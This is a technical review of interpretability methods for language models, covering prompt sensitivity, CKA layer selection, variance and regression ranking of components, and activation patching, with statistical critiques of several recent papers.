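Liu and Chu conclude from the growing distance that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, whereas ResNet, an image classifier, clusters images of the same class. They think this dispersal explains prompt sensitivity. However, they scaled the ResNet vectors to unit length but not the language models' states, so the two results are not directly comparable. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's scaled distances also grew, but between instructions that asked for different things. Testing for clustering would also require comparing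 the distance between templates with the distance between questions, because if the states for different questions move apart even faster than the states for different templates, the model is still clustering prompts by meaning.

One of Liu and Chu's checks shows that a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger actual change. When they repeated the analysis with a random digit as the target token instead of the correct option letter, the bound went up, but the difference in log-probability between prompts was much smaller.

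They also averaged the bound over all layers and compared it with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often two templates disagree on whether the model gets a question right. Within each series, models with a higher average bound had a higher score. But each line is fitted to only three models, or two for Llama3.2, and a straight line can always fit two points perfectly. If each line were equally likely to slope up or down, all four would slope up one time in 16. Models in the same series also differ in size, which could affect both quantities. Even a solid correlation would not show which layer is responsible, since the bound is averaged over all layers.

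### Overwriting one prompt's state with the other's

Liu and Chu followed this up with an intervention. They ran the model on prompt A, replaced its state at one layer with the state from prompt B, and let the remaining layers continue. They then compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that from an ordinary run on prompt B. On Qwen1.5-4B with ARC-Challenge, the results were:

| Where they overwrote the state | Mean difference in log-probability | Reduction |
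|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | – |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 71% |

The difference shrank in all 11 models on all four datasets, and it shrank more when the overwrite was deeper. Liu and Chu take this to confirm that the distance between states causes prompt sensitivity.

The experiment shows that the overwritten state carries information that matters to the answer. The trend with depth is much less informative, because we should expect it wherever the difference comes from. Replacing the states at *every* position would make the two runs identical from that layer onward, and the difference would be exactly 0 at any depth. It wasn't 0, so part of prompt A must have survived the overwrite, as happens when only the last token's state is replaced. Cheng and Kriegeskorte point out that their own intervention,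 which also replaces only that state, leaves the context of the original prompt in place.

After such an overwrite, the attention heads in later layers still read from the tokens of prompt A. The later the overwrite, the fewer layers can still bring in information from that prompt. If it comes three quarters of the way up, only the last quarter of the layers can. An overwrite after the final layer would simply copy the answer from one run to the other, leaving no difference between their scores, because it would replace the vector from which the model computes them.

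The size of the steps doesn't point to a particular part of the network either. The difference fell by 0.83, 0.60 and 0.33 from one depth to the next, and the remaining 0.73 would have to disappear in the final quarter. A sharp drop between two neighbouring layers would have suggested that the relevant information reaches the last token there.

The overwrite also can't separate the effects of the state difference's length and direction, because it removes the whole difference at once. One could test them separately by halving $\Delta h$ or by rotating it without changing its length.

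### Why direction matters as well as size

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, study what happens when a researcher pushes a state in a chosen direction $v$. They measure the effect on the total probability $P$ of the tokens that express some concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the state, so that the push changes the logits by about $Jv$. Let $r$ be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. To first order,

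$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the logits relative to one another. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.1 when $P$ is 1%. Alignment is positive if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to those of other tokens, and negative if it lowers them. It plays a similar role to the cosine that the norm bound leaves out.

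Shafran and Geva found that capacity was concentrated in very few directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated the effective number of directions as $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the output's sensitivity to each direction. The median was between 23 and 47, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. A state difference can therefore be large and still lie almost entirely in directions that barely affect the output.

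They then tested the three factors on 16,000 web texts and 50 concepts. They took each concept's direction from the average difference between texts that express it and texts that don't. When the other two factors were high, low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, the push could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Pushing the state at the last token in the direction for "green" has more than three times the capacity of a push at any earlier token, so a search for the most sensitive position would have picked the last token. But the alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions earlier. As a result, the push at "green" has 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the probability of answering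 "green" as the push at the last token.

The most effective direction for a concept also changes with the context. The directions for two different texts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. So a direction that is effective on one prompt may not work at the same layer on another.

### Choosing layers by CKA and testing them by patching

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, use CKA to pick out layers, then test their choice with an intervention. They compared the states for 100 queries with and without 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) in 17 models, and counted a layer as affected if its average CKA was below 0.95. Two halves of the data under identical prompts gave a CKA of 0.997 ± 0.003. By these figures, the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the mean for identical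 prompts. This is a clear separation, though much smaller than the 300 standard deviations the paper gives.

For the intervention, they ran each model with a system prompt and replaced the activations in the five layers with the lowest CKA by those from a run without it. They did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. The test used 10 queries, all of them requests to write Python code, and the measure was the share of output lines that looked like code. If $\delta$ is the change in that share, a model passed when

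$$|\delta_{\text{low CKA}}| > |\delta_{\text{high CKA}}| + 0.01$$

| Models | Share of layers with CKA below 0.95 | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B) | 4%, 14%, 18%, 19%, 19%, 20% | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Nemotron-Nano-8B, Llama-3.1-70B | 36%, 59%, 64% | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma-1-2B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 33%, 46%, 45% | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, InternLM-2.5-7B | 38%, 50%, 69%, 31% | 4 of 4 |
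| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4% | 0 of 1 |

In the three largest models, the effect was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. SmolLM2-1.7B, the only model that failed, had one affected layer out of 24, so by the paper's definition, four of its five "most affected" layers weren't affected. The same is true of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which passed.

Ten queries of a single kind are weak evidence for a claim about system prompts in general. The margin of 0.01 is also small, amounting to one line of code in every five answers if each answer has 20 lines. Chance is unlikely to explain 16 passes out of 17, but a smaller model that passed narrowly might have failed on a different set of 10 queries. The measure is also crude, because the output contains less code both when the model stops following the system prompt and when the patch garbles the output.

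The choice of control layers is a bigger problem. A layer with high CKA usually has similar states in the two runs, so patching it barely changes the activations. We would therefore expect a small effect even if the layer is important. Patching a low-CKA layer usually changes the activations more, which biases the comparison towards finding a larger effect there.

Depth may also contribute. In Phi-3.5, the Gemma-2 models, OLMo-2 and most of the Qwen models, the steepest fall in CKA came in the last 6% of the layers. If the patched low-CKA layers were mostly late ones, the patch would impose the other run's output almost directly, as in Liu and Chu's deepest overwrite. This explanation fits Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B less well, because their steepest fall came in the first 6%. A fairer control would patch layers at similar depths, with changes of similar size.

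Usama and Chang's main conclusion is that models register safety instructions, such as those to refuse requests about violence or hacking, without acting on them deeply. In the 14 smaller models, these instructions affected only 7% of layers on average, compared with 50% for prompts that assign a persona. But this inference rests mainly on CKA, because the patching test measured code in answers to programming questions and so doesn't show whether safety instructions change refusals.

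CKA could easily miss the effect of a safety instruction. If the instruction shifts all the query's states in the same direction, the centring step removes the shift and CKA stays at 1. Usama and Chang also found that a simple linear classifier could use the state differences in every layer to distinguish the five kinds of system prompt, with an average accuracy of 98%. The states therefore change depending on the kind of instruction, even where CKA hardly changes. To find out whether this change in the states affects refusals, one would have to remove it on harmful requests and count how often the model still refuses.

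## Selecting components by variance and regression

Even when researchers know which layers change, many components in those layers could be responsible for the behaviour. A layer of a mid-sized model has dozens of attention heads, and tools that split its activations into learned features often produce tens of thousands of features. To narrow down the candidates without intervening on every component, researchers rank components by how much their activations vary between versions of a prompt, or fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from the activations.

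### Ranking components by variance

To see which components respond to the word after "Answer", a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write $K$ versions of the prompt that differ only in that word ("carefully", "now", "below" and so on).
2. Run the model on each version and record one number per component, such as the strength of a learned feature or the length of a head's output vector.
3. Normalise the numbers, for example by dividing each by the total for its run, so that a run with high activations everywhere doesn't dominate.
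4. Compute each component's variance over the versions, $\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (\tilde a_v^{(k)} - \bar a_v)^2$, where $\tilde a_v^{(k)}$ is the normalised activation of component $v$ on version $k$ and $\bar a_v$ is its mean.
5. Sort the components and keep the extremes, for instance the top and bottom quarters.

Dividing by the run's total corrects for differences between runs, but not for differences of scale between components. Multiplying a head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 would leave the model's answers exactly the same, yet the variance of the head's value vectors would be 100 times as large. Dividing each component by its own standard deviation would fix this, but every component would then have a variance of 1, so variance could no longer be used to rank them.

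A percentile cut-off also selects components in every experiment. If the researcher labels the top quarter "sensitive", a quarter of the components will get that label even when the answer never changes.

### A four-prompt example

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and its output is twice A's activation. A researcher who doesn't know this runs four prompts.

| Prompt | A | B | Output | Output with B set to 0 | Output with A set to 0 |
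|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Setting component A to zero removes the output, while setting component B to zero changes nothing. A variance ranking still puts B first, because its variance is 13.67 and A's is 1.67. B also has a correlation of 0.98 with the output.

Regression doesn't help if the researcher only has B. The best-fitting line is

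$$\text{output} \approx -0.07 + 0.68\,B$$

and it explains 96% of the variance in the output. When she adds A as a second predictor, the coefficient of A is 2 and that of B drops to 0. The slope of 0.68 came entirely from the missing predictor. In general, if $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the coefficients in the full regression, leaving out A gives B the slope

$$\beta_B + \beta_A\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)} = 0 + 2 \times 0.34 = 0.68$$

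Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if A has no effect or isn't correlated with B, but most components in a transformer are correlated with many others.

Including A works here because the data have no noise. A and B are nearly collinear, meaning that each almost determines the other, so the regression can separate their effects only by using the small part of B that A doesn't predict. Suppose the researcher's measurements of the output are off by half a point on two prompts, so she records 0, 2.5, 3.5 and 6. Because of these two small errors, the regression now gives both components a coefficient of 0.5, and it fits her four numbers perfectly.

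Adding predictors can also hide a real cause. Suppose A affects the output only through a later component C, whose activation is 2A plus a little independent noise, and the output equals C. A regression on both gives C a coefficient of 1 and A a coefficient of 0, although setting A to zero would remove nearly all of the output. A's zero coefficient looks the same in the regression table as B's, even though B had no effect and A's whole effect passes through C.

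When a regression has more components than prompts, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Researchers then usually add a penalty on large coefficients, and this penalty, rather than the data, determines how weight is divided among collinear components. Variance and regression methods are both more reliable when researchers set the activations themselves, as in variance indices computed from interventions and regressions on random ablations.

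### High variance and low importance in trained networks

Trained networks also contain variables like A, with little variance and a large effect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features at once. The easy feature was a linear function of the input and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs perfectly by either feature, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature varied mostly with the easy one.

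Easy features have more variance partly because networks tend to learn them earlier, and whatever a network learns first ends up with more variance. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), point to another reason. A network can compute a nonlinear feature, such as whether a sum is odd or even, in many different ways, which Lampinen and colleagues say spreads the variance thinly over many directions.

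In language models, a few directions hold most of the variance. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 8 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream held about 95% of it. Restricting the stream to those 8 directions in the middle of the model raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.) Even with 256 directions, which held about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was 145, so the model evidently needed information in the remaining 0.1%.

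This experiment doesn't support Salfati's conclusion that the high-variance directions are not the important ones, because showing that would require removing the top 8 directions and keeping the other 760. A second comparison, on Mistral 7B, gives more direct evidence. The 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's state from the middle of the model. By the usual measure of overlap, two random sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 3%, so variance was barely better than chance at finding the predictive directions.

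Salfati writes importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity. In the four-prompt example, B has a large variance and a sensitivity of zero, so its importance is zero. Ranking components by variance effectively treats them all as equally sensitive.

### Regressions with random effects

Prompts in sensitivity experiments come in groups, such as 50 versions of the same question. An ordinary regression would treat these as 50 independent observations. A mixed-effects regression gives each question its own baseline:

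$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + \beta_2 c_{ij} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the behaviour on version $i$ of question $j$, $x_{ij}$ is an internal statistic, and $c_{ij}$ is a control, such as prompt length. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference in behaviour associated with a one-unit difference in the statistic, holding the control fixed. The random intercept $u_j$ shifts the behaviour on all versions of question $j$ by the same amount. The usual model assumes that these shifts are unrelated to $x$, which fails if, say, a head is more active on hard questions. Comparing each version only with other versions of the same question avoids that assumption.

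Researchers report two kinds of explained variance for such models. If $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the part predicted by the $\beta$ terms, $\sigma_u^2$ that of the random intercepts and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ that of the remainder,

$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{conditional}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

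Marginal and conditional $R^2$ can differ a great deal. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended words to questions and predicted whether models would answer correctly. Their predictors were the model, the toxicity of the added word, the length of the question and the rarity of the answer. On ARC-Easy, the marginal $R^2$ was 0.09 and the conditional $R^2$ was 0.51. Most of the explained variance came from differences in difficulty between questions. The coefficient for toxicity was −0.004, a drop of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy per unit of toxicity.

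### "Core" and "variant" features

Shimgekar and colleagues also used variance to look for the features behind these changes in accuracy. They took 300 questions each from ARC-Easy, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (academic subjects), and added one word to the end of each question. The words were polite, random ("banana", "quantum") or insulting, with three levels of severity for the insults. The models had to answer in a single token.

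Random words lowered the accuracy of all seven models, by 7% to 36% of its original value. In six models, they lowered accuracy more than the most toxic words did. When the models could answer freely, most effects shrank and were no longer significant. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adding any word at all when the model must answer in a single token.

They then built attribution graphs for three small models, using a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are trained to approximate the blocks using more interpretable features, and then traces how the active features affect one another and the output. Each feature in the graph has an activation and an influence, which is the share of the final score that the graph attributes to it.

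For every question, Shimgekar and colleagues normalised the activations within each graph and computed each feature's variance across the added words. They called features below the 25th percentile of variance "core" and those above the 75th "variant", and described the core features as supporting stable reasoning. They then measured how much adding a word changed the activation and influence of each group and of randomly chosen features.

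| Average change, ignoring sign | Core | Random | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 41% | 122% | 202% |
| Influence | 40% | 45% | 49% |

The selection rule explains the order of the activation changes. The researchers selected the features whose activations varied most between prompts, so those features changed most. Random features should fall between the most and least variable ones, since they come from the whole range of variance.

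The influence changes are more informative because the selection rule doesn't use influence. Shimgekar and colleagues selected by activation alone, so they argue that the matching order suggests the two groups play distinct computational roles. But influence depends on activation too. In an attribution graph, a feature's direct effect is proportional to its activation, so tripling the activation triples the direct effect if all else stays equal. Given this link, the gap between 49% and 40% is small.

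The gap also isn't consistent. Averaging the reported changes separately for each dataset gives:

| Dataset | Core activation | Variant activation | Core influence | Variant influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 37% | 137% | 28% | 38% |
| GSM8K | 49% | 336% | 49% | 90% |
| MMLU | 38% | 134% | 44% | 20% |

The order reverses on MMLU, where the influence of variant features changed less than half as much as that of core features. The overall ordering depends on GSM8K, where the models' accuracy was close to zero even without an added word. Gemma-2-2B answered 1.3% of the GSM8K questions correctly and LLaMA-3.2-1B 2.7%, and the most toxic words didn't lower either figure. On MMLU, the same words lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 32% to 16%. In these two models, the influence of variant features changed more where accuracy fell less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if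 those features caused the wrong answers.

Percentages also exaggerate the changes in variant features, because these features start from a low level. On ARC-Easy, a polite word raised their average activation from 0.051 to 0.106, an increase of 108%. It lowered the core features' average from 0.280 to 0.168, a fall of 40% but twice as large in absolute terms. The core features' average changed more in absolute terms for all five kinds of word on all three datasets. This may be because the researchers computed the variance over prompts with an added word. A feature that falls by the same amount whichever word is added would then count as stable.

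The most active features for each kind of word suggest a simpler explanation than a shift away from stable reasoning, which is that the features detect the added word. Polite words activated features for "please" and "kindly", "banana" activated a feature for bananas, and profanity activated features for profanity. The same feature was often the most active for all three questions shown. Such features would vary just as much in a model that recognised the word and then ignored it, which would make them like B in the four-prompt example.

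Shimgekar and colleagues then fitted mixed-effects regressions to predict activation or influence from the type of feature, the word's toxicity and their interaction. They also included the model's uncertainty (its entropy and perplexity) and a random intercept for each of the three models. The interaction is the extra toxicity slope for variant features, so their full slope is the sum of the two middle columns.

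| Outcome | Slope for core features | Extra slope for variant features | Marginal / conditional $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, ARC-Easy | 0.200 | 0.367 | 0.44 / 0.59 |
| Activation, GSM8K | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.03 / 0.14 |
| Activation, MMLU | −0.091 | 0.030 | 0.06 / 0.19 |
| Influence, ARC-Easy | 0.158 | 0.310 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Influence, GSM8K | −0.036 | 0.158 | 0.17 / 0.31 |
| Influence, MMLU | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.17 / 0.34 |

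All six interactions are positive and significant, which Shimgekar and colleagues interpret as toxicity selectively amplifying the variant features. This interpretation fits ARC-Easy best. On MMLU, the slope for variant activation is −0.091 + 0.030 = −0.061, so the variant features became less active as toxicity increased, but their activation fell less steeply than that of the core features. The predictors explain 3% of the variance in activation on GSM8K and 6% on MMLU.

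These regressions can't show that the features affect the answer, however well they fit, because their outcome variable is an internal statistic and they don't include correctness. They also use feature type to predict activation, even though the researchers defined the types by activation. Entropy and perplexity describe the output, which comes after the features, so controlling for them could remove or distort part of the relationship under study.

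The graphs also describe the replacement model, not the original. The replacement's accuracy stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the original's in every condition, but some of the effects under study are no larger than that. With random words, accuracy went from 28.0% to 28.3% in the original Qwen3-1.7B but fell from 29.3% to 23.7% in its replacement, so a graph of the replacement would describe a drop that the original didn't have.

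Nobody ablated the selected features. Shimgekar and colleagues leave suppressing them to future work, and warn against treating such results as definitive causal explanations. An obvious experiment would be to reset the variant features to the activations they had without the added word, and check whether this restores correct answers more often than resetting random features in the same way.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

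Double dipping means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) describes a case from biology that closely resembles variance selection. Researchers sort cells into clusters by gene activity, then test which genes differ in activity between the clusters. In simulations with no real differences, 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only 37% of the time.

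Picking the top item from a ranking causes a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The item with the largest measured effect probably got there partly by luck, so its measured effect is too large on average. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, nominal 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, 78% with medium effects and 89% with strong ones. The problem is worst for weak effects, which is also where researchers are most likely to need the statistics. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons widen the intervals enough to be right on average, but in their example the intervals were still too narrow when the wrong candidate had won.

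The simplest remedy is to split the data. Shimgekar and colleagues could have chosen the variant features using half of the words and measured the changes with the other half. This would have removed the part of the ordering that is due to luck, but the ordering would probably have remained, because a feature that detects insults will also respond to new insults. Splitting the data can show that a feature's variance is stable, but to find out whether the feature matters for the answer, the researcher needs an outcome that isn't already part of the selection rule.

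### Head scores and patching results

Chan and colleagues scored each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads for several functions and compared the scores with the results of patching. They also measured how corrupted text changes the model's hidden states.

The induction score measures how strongly a head looks for repetition. The researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice, and measure how much attention each token in the repeat pays to the token that came *after* its counterpart in the original. A head that does this can help the model continue the sequence. The copying score comes from the weights alone. With $E$ the matrix of token embeddings and $U$ the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores over the vocabulary, they compute

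$$C = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

Row $i$ of $C$ shows which tokens the head would promote if it attended only to token $i$. The copying score is the share of 5,000 random tokens that are among the top five in their own row.

They compared these scores with two responses to corrupted text. One is the change in attention entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention over more tokens. The other is recovery, or how much of the damage they can repair by patching in one head's output from the clean text:

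$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{corrupted}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

$O$ is the negative log-likelihood, so a head that undoes all the damage scores 100%. This test covers only random tokens and shuffled tokens, since the other corruptions misalign the text. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare ranks rather than raw values, when 30% of the text is corrupted.

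| Head score | Entropy change, random tokens | Entropy change, shuffling | Recovery, random tokens | Recovery, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.57 | 0.61 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Copying | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Selecting the heads whose attention became more diffuse would have picked out induction heads, but restoring those heads repaired no more of the damage than restoring others. The heads that did help when restored were those with high copying scores, and their attention had changed much less distinctively.

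These correlations pool 16 records for each of 144 heads, or 2,304 rows, and records from the same head are not independent. Treating them as independent would put the standard error of a correlation near 0.02, but with 144 heads it is closer to 0.08. Chan and colleagues report no uncertainty for the pooled figures. They also averaged the records for each head and recalculated, which gave correlations between copying and recovery of 0.76 for random tokens and 0.64 for shuffling.

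Other properties of the heads might explain the link. Heads in some layers may both copy more and affect the output more, and a head that writes larger vectors into the residual stream will tend to have a larger effect whatever it writes. To account for both, Chan and colleagues computed partial rank correlations. They ranked the 144 heads by copying score, by recovery and by the size of $W_V W_O$, written $n$ below. They then fitted two regressions on the ranks $R$:

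$$R_{\text{copying}} = \alpha_{\text{layer}} + \gamma R_{n} + e, \qquad R_{\text{recovery}} = \alpha'_{\text{layer}} + \gamma' R_{n} + e'$$

The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals $e$ and $e'$, which are what remains of each ranking after subtracting the values predicted from the head's layer and size. It was 0.73 for random tokens (95% interval 0.62 to 0.82) and 0.51 for shuffling (0.36 to 0.64). The intervals come from resampling heads within layers, so they don't cover variation between texts, random corruptions or models.

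Patching is an intervention, and it shows that restoring a particular head's output repairs some of the damage. But the researchers didn't change how much any head copies. They only observed that heads that copy more also have higher recovery, and a third property could explain both, just as A explained why B was correlated with the output.

One candidate is general influence on the output, which Chan and colleagues say they can't rule out. The size of $W_V W_O$ measures how much a head can write, but not whether it writes in directions that affect the output. The copying score may partly measure this, because its formula includes $U$, the matrix that produces the model's output scores. To test copying itself, one could restore only the part of a head's clean output that promotes the tokens it attends to, and then, in a separate run, only the rest. If copying is the mechanism, the first part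 should account for most of the recovery.

### When a variance score predicts an intervention

Variance can be a good guide if the planned intervention matches it. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, wanted to make training faster by freezing the attention patterns of some heads halfway through. A frozen head always uses its average pattern, whatever the input, but still carries over the current tokens' values. To choose the heads, they ran $N$ texts of length $T$ through the model and computed

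$$s = \frac{1}{(N-1)T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\|A^{(n)} - \bar A\big\|_F^2$$

where $A^{(n)}$ is the head's attention matrix on text $n$ and $\bar A$ is the average over texts. The score estimates how far the frozen pattern will be from the real one, averaged over the matrix entries. For any fixed pattern $P$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|A-P\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\|A-\mathbb{E}A\|_F^2 + \|P-\mathbb{E}A\|_F^2$$

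The average pattern makes the last term zero, leaving the variance as the error. Li and colleagues state that the score measures this reconstruction error rather than functional importance. A head that always attends to the previous token would score near zero, even if the model relied on it for every word.

They tested the score by freezing heads one at a time in a model with 124 million parameters. Over the 118 heads whose patterns they could store accurately in compact form, the Spearman correlation between the variance score and the increase in loss was 0.72. It fell to 0.54 after they controlled for the head's layer and for how diffuse its attention was. A score based on how much freezing a head would rotate the residual stream vector had a higher correlation, 0.81.

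The ranking of the two scores reversed when the researchers froze 36 of the 144 heads together and continued training. Perplexity was 0.67% higher at the end with the heads chosen by variance and 0.79% higher with those chosen by the rotation score. The effects of single heads aren't additive, and the model can adapt to the change during training.

Low variance was a less reliable guide to which heads to remove. In three further training runs, freezing the attention of the 25% of heads with the lowest variance raised perplexity by 0.66%, while removing them raised it by 0.81%. In another comparison, a score based on the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's output worked better than variance for selecting heads to remove.

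Li and colleagues also trained models to recall the value paired with each key in texts containing 8 pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs. The model with frozen heads got 54% right, while models with ordinary attention or with heads removed got 26% to 29%. The frozen heads were useful for recall, even though ranking components by how much their attention varies would have put them last.

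## Replacing or removing one component

Researchers can use activation patching to test the components that a ranking suggests. It replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt, called the donor. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* both describe this as three runs of the model. For example, a researcher could apply it to a model that answers correctly when the prompt ends in "Answer now" but wrongly when it ends in "Answer carefully".

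1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on "Answer now" and stores the activations.
2. In the changed run (usually known as the corrupted run), she runs it on "Answer carefully" and records the output.
3. In the patched run, she runs "Answer carefully" again but overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. The rest of the model computes as usual.

With the logit difference (LD) as the output measure, the recovery formula from the previous section becomes

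$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the changed run and 1.8 in the patched run, the patch recovers 2.8/4, or 70%, of the effect. The score is negative when a patch makes the answer worse, and it becomes unstable when the clean and changed runs barely differ. If their logit differences are only 0.1 apart, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.2 scores 200%.

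Later components respond to the patch, so the score covers every route from the component to the output. Path patching lets the patch reach only one chosen later component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that path patching can distinguish a component that works entirely through a second component from one that affects the output directly while the second only adjusts the strength of its signal. Ordinary patching can give the same results in both cases.

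### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied it to gender bias in language models. The treatment was a change of prompt, and the intermediate variables were the model's components.

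In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to look for the parts of a model that recall facts. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the model completes with "Seattle". To create the changed run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. *Week 5*, a set of course notes from Northeastern, defines the average indirect effect as this recovery averaged over many prompts. The effect was largest for MLP blocks in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

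The noise may have exaggerated this result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject with another real one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a real replacement.

### Restoring or inserting

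Restoring a clean activation, as in the three runs above, tests whether a component is sufficient for the output, and inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two effects are equal if components contribute additively, but they can differ completely if components interact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of an output that needs both of two components (AND) or either one (OR). In the table, 1 means the output is right and 0 means it is wrong.

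| How A and B combine | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean | Effect of restoring A | Effect of corrupting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Restoring therefore misses A in the AND case, and inserting misses it in the OR case. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two effects as an interaction term:

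$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{inserted}} + Y_{\text{changed}}$$

Here $Y_{\text{restored}}$ is the output of the changed run with one clean activation, and $Y_{\text{inserted}}$ is the output of the clean run with one corrupted activation. The term is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 when the components' effects are additive. The effect of inserting the corrupted activation always equals the effect of restoring the clean one plus this term.

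They then ranked all the attention heads of several models by both effects. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, and the two prompts differed in a single word, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. Another task was indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The correlation was 0.919 when the changed prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15, so the two procedures would have produced nearly unrelated lists of important heads.

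The interaction grows with how far the change of prompt moves both the component and everything that bypasses it, and with the curvature of the function that the later layers compute. Prompts that differ by one word, such as "carefully" and "now", should therefore keep the interaction small. This may explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun, found the two effects about equal and assumed there was no interaction.

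Even together, the two tests miss some interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why with two components, A and B, where B reads A's output and normally copies it. Suppose both activations, $a$ and $b$, are 0 in the clean run, and the output is either $b$ or $b + 5a(b-a)$. Patching A to 1 also sets B to 1, so both formulas give 1. Patching B to 1 leaves A at 0, and both formulas again give 1. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to set A to 1 while holding B at 0, which gives 0 under the first formula and −5 under the second.

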